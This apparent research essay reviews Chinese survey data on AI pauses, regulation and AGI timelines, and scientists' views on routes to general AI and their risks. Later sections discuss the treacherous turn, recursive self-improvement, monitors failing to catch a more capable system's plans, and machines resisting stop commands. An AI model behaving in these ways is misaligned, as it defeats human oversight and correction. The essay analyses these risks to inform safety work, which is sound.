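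The framework would also apply to models "used in social services", meaning models already serving the public. A laboratory could obey strict rules on its products while still training a more powerful system, which is the activity the pause letter addressed.

The answer options also mattered. Nearly 30% of respondents said a pause would not be effective, and some of them may have liked the idea in principle. CLAI reports no such answer for the framework, so someone who thought the framework desirable but unenforceable would probably have said yes.

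Large-model practitioners, who would have to comply with the framework, supported it least of the groups CLAI reports, at 81.43% (57 of 70, on the same assumption about the group's size). Support was 93.22% among other AI and machine-learning researchers and 100% among psychologists and cognitive scientists, though there may have been only 17 people in the last group. It is still notable that a large majority of practitioners accepted mandatory rules, but this would be stronger evidence if CLAI had named a rule that could delay a launch.

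### Students at two elite universities

A survey from the following year shows nearly the same contrast in a very different group. Between 18 and 20 April 2024, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) polled 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University, through the universities' "Treehole" forums, which only their current students can enter. Each respondent received a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan. The payment probably drew in some students with no special interest in AI, which makes the sample better in that respect than one made up of people who wanted to talk about the subject.

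The survey was open to students in any subject, so many of them will never work in AI, and the rest are at most future researchers. Their views matter here because the two universities train many of the people who will later run China's laboratories and ministries, but they can't replace the views of people who build models now.

Four in five students agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed. Men were somewhat more optimistic than women (83% against 76%). Fewer students agreed (35%) than disagreed (43%) with "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide", and 21% were neutral or uncertain. Most students (85%) agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed.

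Support for a pause was only two points higher among the students than in CLAI's survey, while opposition was almost 13 points higher. One likely reason is that the students could not answer that a pause would be ineffective. If so, many of the 167 people who gave that answer in 2023 would have opposed a pause if that option had not been offered. This is only a guess, because the two samples differ in many ways.

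Corvino and Li compare their results with polls of American adults, including some by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which asked about both a pause and regulation in 2023.

| Group | Support a pause | Support mandatory rules or regulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAI's respondents, 2023 | 33% | 91% | 58 points |
| Tsinghua and Peking students, 2024 | 35% | 85% | 50 points |
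| American adults, 2023 | 51% | 70% | 19 points |

Compared with the American adults, the Chinese students were 16 points less favourable to a pause and 15 points more favourable to regulation. The word "regulation" is as vague in America as in China, so its vagueness alone cannot explain why the gap between support for regulation and support for a pause is so much larger among the Chinese students. Their optimism about AI could explain their lower support for a pause, but hardly their higher support for regulation, because optimists in other countries usually want less regulation, as Corvino and Li remark.

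Political caution is another possible explanation. The answers were anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that some may have given the answer they thought the state would like. They identify the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States as politically sensitive. However, another American poll they cite found 82% in favour of regulation, so a figure as high as 85% could arise without fear of the state. Americans who answered Rethink Priorities' question on the pause read that technology leaders had signed the letter, which may have raised support. The safest conclusion is that Chinese respondents in both surveys welcomed government control of AI much more readily than a pause in its development.

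The students' answers about existential risk depended heavily on what Corvino and Li asked them to compare. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the risks that AI poses, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-place votes (27%), and existential risk received the second most. Counting all the places on each student's list, existential risk came third, after surveillance and misinformation. These rankings are compatible, because a student can think that extinction is unlikely and that nuclear war is its most likely cause, and still rank existential risk high among the dangers of AI.

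Only 17% of the students were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% were not. In the 2021 survey, 68% said that strong AI poses an existential risk. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap doesn't show that concern collapsed in three years. The 2021 survey asked a yes-or-no question that encouraged people to suppose that strong AI exists, whereas Corvino and Li asked how worried people were about AI in general. Half of their students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans someday, but a third did not, and that third had less reason to worry.

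Although most of the students were optimistic about AI, 61% disagreed that it will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed.

### When researchers expect human-level machines

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues gives the clearest sign that researchers from China expect human-level machines early. The forecast was 28 years (about 2044) for people with Chinese first degrees and 76 years (about 2092) for those with American first degrees. The combined forecasts for each region reached a 50% chance after 30 years for Asia as a whole and 74 years for North America.

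Seniority and citations do not explain the difference. Grace and colleagues fitted a regression to the logarithm of each person's median forecast, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and how they framed the question. The coefficient for North America relative to Asia was 1.05, which means North Americans expected to wait about 2.9 times (*e*^1.05) as long as otherwise similar respondents from Asia. The standard error of 0.21 gives a plausible range of about 1.9 to 4.3 times. Europeans expected to wait about 1.7 times as long as respondents from Asia.

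The size of the gap in years depends on the task, however. Here are the forecasts, in years from 2016, for a 50% chance that machines could do each of the following:

| Task or job | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply | 30 | 74 |
| All human occupations | 104 | 169 |
| AI research | 109 | 124 |
| Surgery | 31 | 41 |
| Retail sales | 10 | 20 |
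| Truck driving | 10 | 11 |

The forecasts in the first two rows should be about the same, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation. Grace and colleagues asked a separate subset of respondents about occupations. Among people educated in Asia, this change of wording moved the forecast by 74 years, more than the 44-year gap between Asia and North America. Respondents from Asia gave earlier dates than North Americans in every row, so the direction of the difference looks solid, but the 44-year figure applies to only one wording. Europeans gave 80 years for AI research, earlier than either group in the table.

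AI Impacts, the research group behind that survey, found the same regional pattern in 2022 and 2023. Zeng and Sun thought Chinese scholars might expect strong AI later than researchers abroad, but most of the conflict disappears when we compare figures that measure the same thing. The most common answer in the 2021 survey was 2050, only six years later than the date researchers with Chinese first degrees gave in 2016, and about four decades earlier than the date given by those with American first degrees.

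About 89% of the 2021 respondents chose some date for the arrival of strong AI, and "after 2120" was the second most popular choice. Zeng and Sun misread these figures, which were their own, and Corvino and Li have since repeated the mistake in a stronger form, writing that around 90% believed strong AI would appear only "after 2120".

The form of the question partly explains why that answer differs so much from a typical forecast of 2044. Zeng and Sun asked for one date, so a person who thought strong AI very unlikely but not impossible could easily choose "after 2120". Grace and colleagues asked each person either for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or for the chance within 10, 25 and 50 years. A doubter could therefore give a low chance for an early year without naming a distant century. The samples also differed. About seven in ten of the 2021 respondents worked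 outside AI, while everyone in the 2016 survey had published at leading machine-learning conferences.

Another difference is where respondents live, since many of those with Asian first degrees had left Asia. Grace and colleagues count a researcher who graduated from Tsinghua and spent ten years at a laboratory in California as Chinese, and an American working in Shanghai as American.

GovAI's *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, an older survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, found that nearly 60% of respondents based outside the United States saw more than a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. Only 10% of those based outside China said the same of China, which appealed mostly to people who had grown up there or nearby. Researchers working in China are therefore likely to have been educated in the region, though others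 who studied in China may well work abroad.

The published regional results don't show whether researchers who left China and those who stayed have the same expectations. If they do, the early forecasts are probably related to education or to the kind of person who enters the field in China. If the early forecasts come mainly from emigrants, they may result from working at the most ambitious foreign laboratories, and the figure of 28 years would be a poor guide to opinion within China.

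### Researchers worldwide in 2024

A much larger international survey includes people who work in China, but its published results do not show what they think. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. The team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people, of whom 5,318 (5.3%) completed the questionnaire, and analysed 4,260 responses after leaving out people who had not ticked the consent form. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the team collected the answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024.

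Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country they work in, 8% named China, or about 300 people. O'Donovan and colleagues report no separate results for them. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about six points, small enough to detect large differences from researchers elsewhere. The group would still leave out many Chinese AI researchers, because the questionnaire was only in English and went only to people who publish in English.

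Among all respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits balance or outweigh its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the team did not define AGI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, also describes a sense of inevitability among researchers. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

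O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most. Malicious use came first, with 11%. But the team sorted the written answers into narrow categories, and counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, about the same as malicious use. A researcher may also give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The Chinese students' rankings have the same problem, because a risk's rank does not show how probable or how serious a person thinks it is.

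### What these surveys have not asked researchers in China

Of these surveys, CLAI's April 2023 questionnaire came closest to asking the builders of large models in China whether they would stop, and it probably reached about 70 of them. In a separate survey of more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries by the publisher Elsevier, 68% of Chinese respondents said AI tools give them more choices, compared with 29% in the United States, according to Yicai's *China Is Making Most Effective Use of AI in Research*. Those respondents came from all fields of science, and the question was about using AI in their own work.

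None of the surveys described here reports how likely researchers working in China think it is that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. AI Impacts asked conference authors for these probabilities, but its regional comparisons group them by where they earned their first degree, not where they work. The surveys also had no separate questions for people in China about whether human-level machines and superintelligence should be developed.

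CLAI's respondents and the students could support or oppose a six-month pause, but nobody asked them what conditions would change their minds. Some might accept a pause if American laboratories stopped at the same time and inspectors could verify it. Others might accept one only after a model had shown a particular dangerous ability, such as copying itself to outside computers. The CLAI respondents who said a real stop was impossible might answer differently if the question assumed that it was possible.

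Questions about mandatory rules could be equally specific. Researchers could say whether an outside body should have the power to block a release, whether the rules should also cover training, and how many months of delay to their own model they would accept. O'Donovan and colleagues report that when members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence faced a similar choice, 77% of the 475 who responded preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. China's learned societies could put the same choice to their own members.

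## The technical disagreement over whether and how to build general AI

The surveys asked people in China whether to build strong AI, but not how. Researchers who have argued publicly about these questions disagree on both, and several prefer a particular method partly because they expect it to leave people in control.

The argument is older than ChatGPT. In June 2015, CCF's magazine ran a column in which William Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether the theory of a coming "singularity", when machines overtake people, was science or junk. A few months earlier, an American blog post on superintelligence had spread across WeChat in translation. At a CAAI conference in May 2017, a panel that included Huang Tiejun debated whether deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, could lead to general AI or researchers needed another route. 活动家's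 *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017) is a transcript of the session.

### Whether to build it at all

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, thinks computer scientists should not try to build strong AI. He argued this in a 2018 essay in CCF's magazine and made a similar case at a forum of Chinese scientists that Zhao published as *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022). He said there that the aim of AI is to make tools that obey and help people, and he saw no need to create self-conscious organisms that might disobey humans or take their place. Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), agreed. He called a machine with the whole of human intelligence "neither possible nor necessary" and thought special-purpose algorithms were sufficient.

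On this view, people keep control by never building machines that could escape it. But Zhou connects disobedience with self-consciousness, and a machine without self-consciousness may still resist correction if the correction would interrupt its goal. The psychologist Fu Xiaolan objected at the forum that a machine working alongside people as a counterpart would need self-consciousness and a grasp of human emotion. Zhou replied that algorithms can exhibit emotion without having any. This answers Fu, but it also means that a tool could come to behave much like the organisms Zhou wants nobody to build.

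Liu (2021), who worked at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, made a related argument in *“Weak AI” is Likely to Never Become “Strong AI”*, that current methods will not lead to strong AI anyway. He used the terms in roughly Searle's sense, in which weak AI only acts as if it had human intelligence. He counted research towards strong AI only if it gave a new and useful clue about how human intelligence arises or how to reproduce its mechanisms in a machine, which most deep learning does not. He concluded that weak AI had advanced faster than anyone expected, while strong AI was almost as weak as it had been decades before. He added that the field had no good way to measure progress, because a machine could pass Turing's conversation test without understanding anything.

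Zhou and Liu both compare AI to aircraft, which fly without copying birds. The comparison supports their view that useful machines need not resemble people, but it gives little reason to think such machines could be controlled. Aircraft fly faster than any bird, and a machine could likewise outdo people at every task while still being "weak" in Liu's sense.

### Keeping people in the system

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University wants machines and people to work as one system. Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017), in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, argued that machines cannot completely replace people, because human life is too uncertain and many of its problems are open-ended. They described two designs. One keeps a person in the loop to step in when the machine is unsure of its answer. The other builds a model of human cognition into the learning system.

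Pan Yunhe, a former president of Zhejiang University, included the same idea in "AI 2.0", his programme for the next stage of the field. The programme also covered learning from big data, cooperation among crowds of people and machines over the internet, reasoning across text, images and sound, and autonomous systems. Official interest in the hybrid route has lasted. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still listed it among the ways to reach general AI.

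Only the design with a person in the loop directly helps people control the machine, because that person can refuse what it proposes. This is a useful check only if the supervisor understands the proposal and has time to examine it. As machines get faster and more capable, the supervisor will approve more and more proposals without being able to judge them, and a company that removes the supervisor will save money. The approach therefore suits medical diagnosis, where a doctor already makes the decision, better than it suits a machine that outperforms its supervisor. Pan's programme also included autonomous systems, so it never promised to keep a person in every loop.

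### Imitating the brain

In his 2015 "superbrain" article, Huang Tiejun saw no fundamental barrier to machines matching or surpassing the human brain, according to Elmgren's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He thought engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or in simulation. He expected progress to come from copying the brain's functions, from more data, and from electronic parts that outperform neurons. In his view, machines could also run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves.

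Huang thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. In 2015 he expected AGI to arrive around 2045 and to run on analogue hardware. In 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as humans do, do anything they can do, and run orders of magnitude faster. The 2025 forecast can't be clearly judged right or wrong, because he did not say what evidence would settle the question. In 2023 he had pointed out that language models had more general knowledge than any individual.

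Zeng Yi, who led the 2021 survey, also builds brain-inspired systems at CASIA, mainly using spiking neural networks. The units in these networks send pulses, as biological neurons do, instead of passing numbers to the next layer as in ordinary artificial networks, and the timing of the pulses carries information. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) quotes Zeng's view that people can achieve AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the structure of the human brain and the mechanisms of evolution. Today's networks are trained by backpropagation, a compute-intensive procedure that passes errors backwards through the network. Xu Bo, CASIA's director, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming would improve or replace it with learning rules closer to the brain's own.

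Zeng thus expects a machine to be beneficial because it resembles us. Huang hoped in 2015 that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, though he admitted that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. In their 2021 paper, Huang, Gao Wen and others considered using evolutionary algorithms to give AGI human values, but said that only emulating a whole brain could reproduce them. Resemblance to humans is a weak basis for control, because human brains produce cruelty and rebellion as well as kindness. A faithful copy would have the same range of motives and might also run thousands of times faster.

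At the 2022 forum, Zhou doubted that imitating the brain would work at all. He said researchers had explored spiking networks for half a century with very limited success in producing better algorithms. In his view, researchers can get ideas about what to attempt from brain science, but they usually have to find the method in mathematics and engineering. The neuroscientist Gu Yong put the human brain at 86 billion neurons, each with as many as 1,000 connections, for a total of up to 86 trillion. He did not think anyone could map them within 50 or 100 years, so by his estimate a map would come no earlier than 2072, about 27 years after Huang's date for AGI. A rough approximation may be enough for Huang's purposes, but nobody knows how rough it could be. The vision scientist He Sheng warned that, with present knowledge, scientists could not tell what a zebrafish remembers even from a full wiring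 map of its much simpler brain.

### Small data and big tasks

Zhu Songchun founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) on the premise that large language models are a dead end. He describes them as "big data, small task" because they learn from enormous amounts of text by doing one simple task, predicting the next word. He wants instead an agent that learns from little data and handles tasks nobody specified in advance. Hannas and colleagues report that he compared China's language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He complains that the models are impossible to interpret, may leak data, have no cognitive architecture, and lack causal and mathematical reasoning.

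Zhu also made a political argument in the January 2025 interview with Yuan. He said that the American account of AI presents data, computing power and chips as insurmountable barriers, which discourages other countries and draws their capital to the United States. He thought China's rush in 2023 to launch a hundred rival models had wasted resources on imitation. *‘Giving machines a heart’* (Cai, 2025) reports a similar warning from him about "chaotic investment".

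The political argument doesn't support the technical one, because a belief that enriches American companies can still be true. Zhu is also inconsistent about data. In the same interview, he counted the "massive data resources" of China's large population as a national advantage, which would matter much less if small data were enough.

Zhu makes control part of the design. BIGAI's architecture has three parts, cognition, utility and value, and the values are meant to give the machine its own reasons to explore and act. He argues that people distrust large models because they doubt both what the models can do and whether the models share their values. So his evaluation method, the Tong Test, scores values as well as abilities such as vision, language and movement. The value scale runs from elementary self-value up to group value.

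Hannas and colleagues infer that the leadership also favors this approach because a machine with the Party's values built in would stay within bounds and reinforce official ideology. Zhu does say that models must understand human values before anyone can rely on them in areas important to the economy and people's livelihood.

Zhu wants a machine that finds its own tasks and decides by its own values. If the designers get those values slightly wrong, the machine will pursue the wrong ends on its own initiative, whereas a passive system would wait for instructions. A machine that scored well on the Tong Test might still behave differently once it had more power or faced a situation the testers had not imagined.

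### Combining knowledge with data

Zhang Bo, a senior academician at Tsinghua, divides AI into three generations. The first consisted of symbolic expert systems, which were rigid and limited because they applied human-written rules. The second learns from data, and in his view it lacks robustness, explainability and controllability. His proposed "third-generation AI" would combine the two approaches, drawing on knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

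A system that reasons partly from explicit knowledge may be easier to control because people can inspect and correct that knowledge, which they cannot do with billions of numerical weights. Even so, Elmgren quotes Zhang as saying that people who want intelligent machines "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and must allow them some freedom and initiative.

Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, similarly wants to combine large generative models with physical first principles and knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. In such plans, somebody has to supply the knowledge, which is a long-standing problem. Expert systems were rigid because nobody could write down everything a competent person knows, and a hybrid has the same problem wherever it relies on written knowledge. If it relies mostly on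 the learned part instead, it has the opacity that Zhang Bo wanted to escape.

### Scaling language models

According to the consultancy Sinolytics, several leading Chinese companies have openly named AGI as their goal but disagree about how to get there. Sinolytics treats large models as the dominant route. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* names DeepSeek as one of the companies aiming at AGI.

The case for scaling rests on a pattern called the scaling law. When developers enlarge a network and train it with more data and computing power, its errors in predicting text fall at a fairly steady rate. Many of its other abilities improve too. Supporters of scaling argue that a model can predict text very well only if it has learned to reason about what the text describes.

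Some people who build large models in China only partly share this view. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, says the scaling law "still has a long way to go" but does not guarantee AGI. He thinks that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world" and that studying the brain may inspire better designs.

In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues doubted that scaling alone could succeed. They argued that neural networks fill gaps between the examples they have seen and do not store facts separately from guesses, so false statements are inherent in the design. They also argued that language models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning. Methods that make a model write out intermediate steps, which they thought were probably behind OpenAI's o1, improved results in their view but did not fix the defect.

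Developers who scale language models mostly control them through further training. People rate a model's answers, and the training adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Hannas and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the model will behave as trained on new questions. They cite a study in which the same model resolved the same moral dilemma differently in different languages. They also suggest that Beijing supports other routes partly because large models are hard to censor. This argument is weaker, because Chinese companies have launched many models that passed the regulator's tests, although large models do sometimes produce forbidden answers.

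### What CSET counted

Looking at a few prominent scientists doesn't show how much work goes into each route, but CSET has tried to measure the whole effort from publications. For its largest study, from 2023, it collected 850 papers by scientists with Chinese affiliations, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, on subjects it considered precursors to AGI.

The analysts drew up search terms in Chinese and English for a dozen topics, including artificial emotion, robot navigation, brain-like chips and common-sense reasoning. They ran them through journal databases and the open internet, and experts discarded pure neuroscience and routine applications. The analysts then looked for more work by the people who wrote the best papers and searched conference proceedings and research institutes' websites. More than 2,000 people had written the 850 papers. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun, Xu Bo and Zeng Yi were among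 the ten most prolific.

CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. The papers do show Chinese scientists working on abilities that AGI would need, but they are weaker evidence of an intent to build it, since a method for recognising objects from a few pictures is just as useful in a factory camera. Only 61 of the papers are in the separate category for work on AGI itself rather than on a specific technical problem. CSET also says that the sample does not represent Chinese AI research as a whole and that outsiders cannot reproduce its experts' choices.

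One of CSET's checks is partly circular. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) had already identified 20 organisations with a focus on AGI. Seventeen of them appeared in the later collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. But the analysts had searched specifically for scientists whom CSET's earlier research had identified, so these organisations were bound to be well represented.

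The best-known result is that five Beijing institutions account for 70% of the papers:

| Institution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| CASIA | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 |
| BIGAI | 39 |
| Sum | 587 |

The 70% is too high because 587 is the sum of the five institutions' counts, so a paper whose authors belong to two of them is counted twice. Such papers must be common, since CASIA and the university both belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and share staff, and BIGAI works closely with Peking and Tsinghua. Beijing is still very probably the main centre, since the largest count outside the city was Zhejiang University's 61. The United States was the most common foreign connection, with 66 papers. Authors named the University of California, Los Angeles, 28 times, which CSET attributes to Zhu's 18 years running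 a research centre there.

For their 2025 report on language models, Hannas and colleagues searched for papers that mention both general AI and language models. They found 78, dropped 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 that address obstacles to reaching general AI with language models. They see these papers as evidence that major parts of China's AI community doubt that language models will lead to general AI.

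Many of the 24 papers would fit the opposite view equally well. Some are about fine-tuning models more efficiently or adapting them to specialist subjects, and a researcher may fix a fault in language models because he expects them to succeed. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, who each founded a company that builds large language models, co-wrote one of the papers. Hannas and colleagues also don't count the papers that favour scaling, so their selection isn't evidence of which opinion is more common.

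They have better evidence that the state supports several routes to general AI. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued a plan for general AI with four items on large models and a fifth on "new paths", including brain-inspired and embodied intelligence. In April 2024 the city's Haidian district, which has more than 90 developers of large models, added a three-year plan for embodied AI.

Analysts disagree about whether this amounts to a race for AGI. CSET's report on Wuhan says China and the United States are in one. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls that account misleading and says China's strategy puts long-term development goals first. Sinolytics notes that the central government has not formally made AGI a policy goal, although the 2017 national plan listed AGI theory as a subject for exploratory research. The publications fit either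 account, because scientists can pursue AGI for years with public money while the leadership cares mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals.

### What progress in language models has changed

Claims about what computers cannot do have held up worst. Lin Huimin, the computer scientist who chaired the 2022 forum, said it was proven that computers cannot automatically generate programs from arbitrary requirements. Lin concluded that only humans can write programs, because programming takes creativity. But no human programmer can satisfy every arbitrary requirement either, and language models now write large amounts of working code from ordinary descriptions.

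Progress in 2025 and 2026 has also weakened Zhu's complaint about mathematical reasoning. Developers trained language models to work through a problem before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. The models became far better at mathematics and programming. This counts against the claim by Hannas and colleagues that such methods leave the real defect in place. If the defect remains, it prevents much less than they expected. Tan's case for special-purpose algorithms is also weaker, because a single model now does work that once needed many separate systems.

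Imitating the brain can no longer be called the only way to build AI with broad abilities. In 2015, Huang expected progress to come from developments including the accumulation of data and copying the brain, and so far data has mattered much more. Zeng's claim that only brain-like AI would be truly beneficial is harder to test, because a language model can become very capable without showing whether he was right. Later developments partly support Zhang Bo's position. Developers now routinely connect language models to search engines, databases and calculators, which combines learned patterns with explicit knowledge. But they did this by extending second-generation systems, and the models themselves are still opaque.

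Better results in mathematics and programming do not satisfy the demand for embodiment, since a model can prove theorems without being able to tidy a kitchen. They neither strengthen nor weaken Zhou's argument that people should not build such machines, but they make it more urgent.

Huang is the scientist who has most clearly changed his position. BAAI developed Wudao, one of China's first large language models, and he now accepts that scaling will continue to bring gains. He names large models, embodied learning and brain emulation as three paths to AGI, and thinks success depends on integrating them. Zhou and Tan spoke at the forum before ChatGPT was released, so their remarks may not reflect their current views.

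BIGAI's approach still had advocates in 2026. In May, Caixin's commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) said that scaling was "hitting a wall" and that leading researchers were quietly abandoning it. It presented BIGAI's architecture as China's "second growth curve" and predicted that AGI unlike current models would arrive by 2030. The claim that scaling was hitting a wall was doubtful, since the leading language models were still improving quickly.

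The commentary's evidence for the alternative was mostly commercial. BIGAI and a Shanghai venture-capital firm opened an incubator in August 2025, and it had gathered more than 200 companies in fields such as protein research and railway inspection. One start-up that Caixin named makes RAGFlow, which finds documents for language models to use in their answers. Sales of such products would not show that Zhu's architecture can reach AGI. Better evidence would be a BIGAI system that matched the leading language models on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks after learning from far less data.

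## The risks senior scientists describe and the safeguards they propose

Several Chinese scientists who want to build general AI have also written about how it could go wrong. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, with five others, wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI strategy. Liu and colleagues complained that China's academics and companies concentrated on developing AI and rarely thought about how to make AGI safe.

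### The 2021 paper on the risks of AGI

Liu and colleagues say the danger comes from models that nobody can interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and machine "consciousness" that nobody can control.

If people can't see how a system reaches its answers, they can't tell whether something irrelevant has influenced them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a medical system running on brain-like hardware. Doctors could estimate how often it was right, but they would not know which facts about a patient had led to a particular diagnosis.

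Their examples of unreliable algorithms and hardware are ordinary engineering failures. A European rocket launch failed because a number was too large for the hardware, and they blame Wall Street's "flash crash" on a faulty assumption in an automated system. Such mistakes would do more damage in a machine that people relied on for everything.

The danger these scientists attribute to "consciousness" is largely recursive self-improvement. People can control the first version of an AGI, but it could then design the rules for its own development far more efficiently than people could.

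Liu and colleagues would judge the risk from an AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour. On ability, they watch for when computers can design AI without people. On motives, they borrow the "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A weak AI is harmless because people can control it, but once it surpasses them, they can't be sure it will keep obeying. On behaviour, they compare people's relationship to an AGI with delegating work to an agent. An AGI could devise its own strategies, so good behaviour in early tests would be poor evidence that it would be reliable later. This is the paper's most important argument, because many later safety proposals depend on tests.

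For the research stage, they propose making models interpretable, constraining the machine's basic values, and setting technical standards. The plan for values is the most concrete. One network would learn values and another would choose actions. Since the values network would be hard to restrict directly, programmers would add explicit rules to the action network to block particular wrong actions. A separate monitor would track the system's behaviour over time and interrupt it if necessary. The rules could miss a harmful plan if each step were permitted. Safety would then depend on the monitor, which would have to recognise the plans of a system more capable than itself.

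The proposed standards are less about safety than the paper's title suggests. The standards for network components and training methods would mostly make models easier to transfer and faster to run on specialised chips.

While AGI is in use, Liu and colleagues want developers to prevent human error and abuse, select the machine's motives, and give it human values. They acknowledge that an AI with the goal of keeping people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles, and that an AI with good motives might lose them as its intelligence grew.

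The Chinese text confirms Elmgren's point in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* that "consciousness" is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues name *zizhu yishi* (自主意识, "autonomous consciousness") as a source of danger, but they also want researchers to explore "meta-learning", or learning how to learn, so that AGI can develop *zizhu yishi* as humans do. Taken literally, their proposal would create the property they fear. Elmgren also doubts their claim that meta-learning would make models easier to interpret, because a general mechanism for learning could be more abstract than the skills it produces.

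This criticism weakens the remedies more than the warning. The treacherous turn requires only that a machine's goals conflict with people's and that it behave well for as long as people can stop it, so the machine need not be conscious in any sense.

Liu and colleagues considered catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion, but they did not ask anyone to stop. They wanted people to design a "controlled" explosion, with starting conditions that would keep the outcome within acceptable limits. They did not explain how to find those conditions.

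### Huang's spear and shield

Huang has since distinguished sudden technological risks, such as the first atomic bomb, which alarm everyone at once, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers. He considers the low-quality text that language models produce a gradual risk.

When asked in a mid-2025 interview whether advancing both capability and safety was contradictory, Huang said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it might be too sharp. (The Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun*, literally means "spear-shield".) He also claimed that the 2023 pause letter, which he had signed, was why GPT-5 had not yet appeared. Elmgren finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

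Huang's two positions are compatible if he supported the pause to give people developing safeguards time to catch up. A six-month pause does not reduce the capabilities AI already has, though as Elmgren remarks, it does interrupt their improvement. The positions conflict if Huang now thinks any slowing of capability development is wrong, but his praise for the letter suggests that he does not. He may simply expect developers to keep going whatever anyone signs. He has also doubted whether people will invest as much in managing risks as in development.

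The metaphor of spear and shield suits misuse better than loss of control. A bank can build stronger defences against criminals who use AI, because it can test those defences against today's attacks and repair them after a failure. In a treacherous turn, the AI itself is the opponent, and the defence has to work the first time against a system stronger than any its makers have tested. Huang's own 2021 paper therefore gives a good reason to slow down until such a defence exists.

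### Zhang Bo on misuse, accidents and control

Zhang Bo distinguishes deliberate misuse of AI (*lanyong*, 滥用) from accidents (*wuyong*, 误用), and proposes different safeguards for each. The distinction is useful because laws can deter misuse but not unintended errors. Against misuse, he wants legal limits and pressure from public opinion. For accidents, he wants rigorous evaluations, supervision throughout research, development and use, and measures prepared in advance to repair any damage.

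In a 2022 speech, Zhang treated fraud using fake video as an already serious problem but dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons. Other establishment figures have since taken that danger seriously. According to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the July 2025 World AI Conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

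Zhang also said in 2022 that scientists had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It describes two senses of the term, one in which a system fails to follow its rules or people's wishes, and another in which people lose the ability to manage the system. Zhang was evidently using the first, milder sense, since people in 2022 could still switch off a neural network that misbehaved.

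He has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines need restriction and regulation. This fear follows from his view that intelligence conflicts with complete obedience.

The conflict is real, but it depends on which freedoms people give the machine. A delivery robot must be free to choose its route, but it can do that without being able to refuse a command to stop. Long, open-ended tasks are more difficult because a machine that is good at getting around obstacles may come to treat the stop command as another obstacle, even if nobody gave it permission.

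### The AI-45° Law

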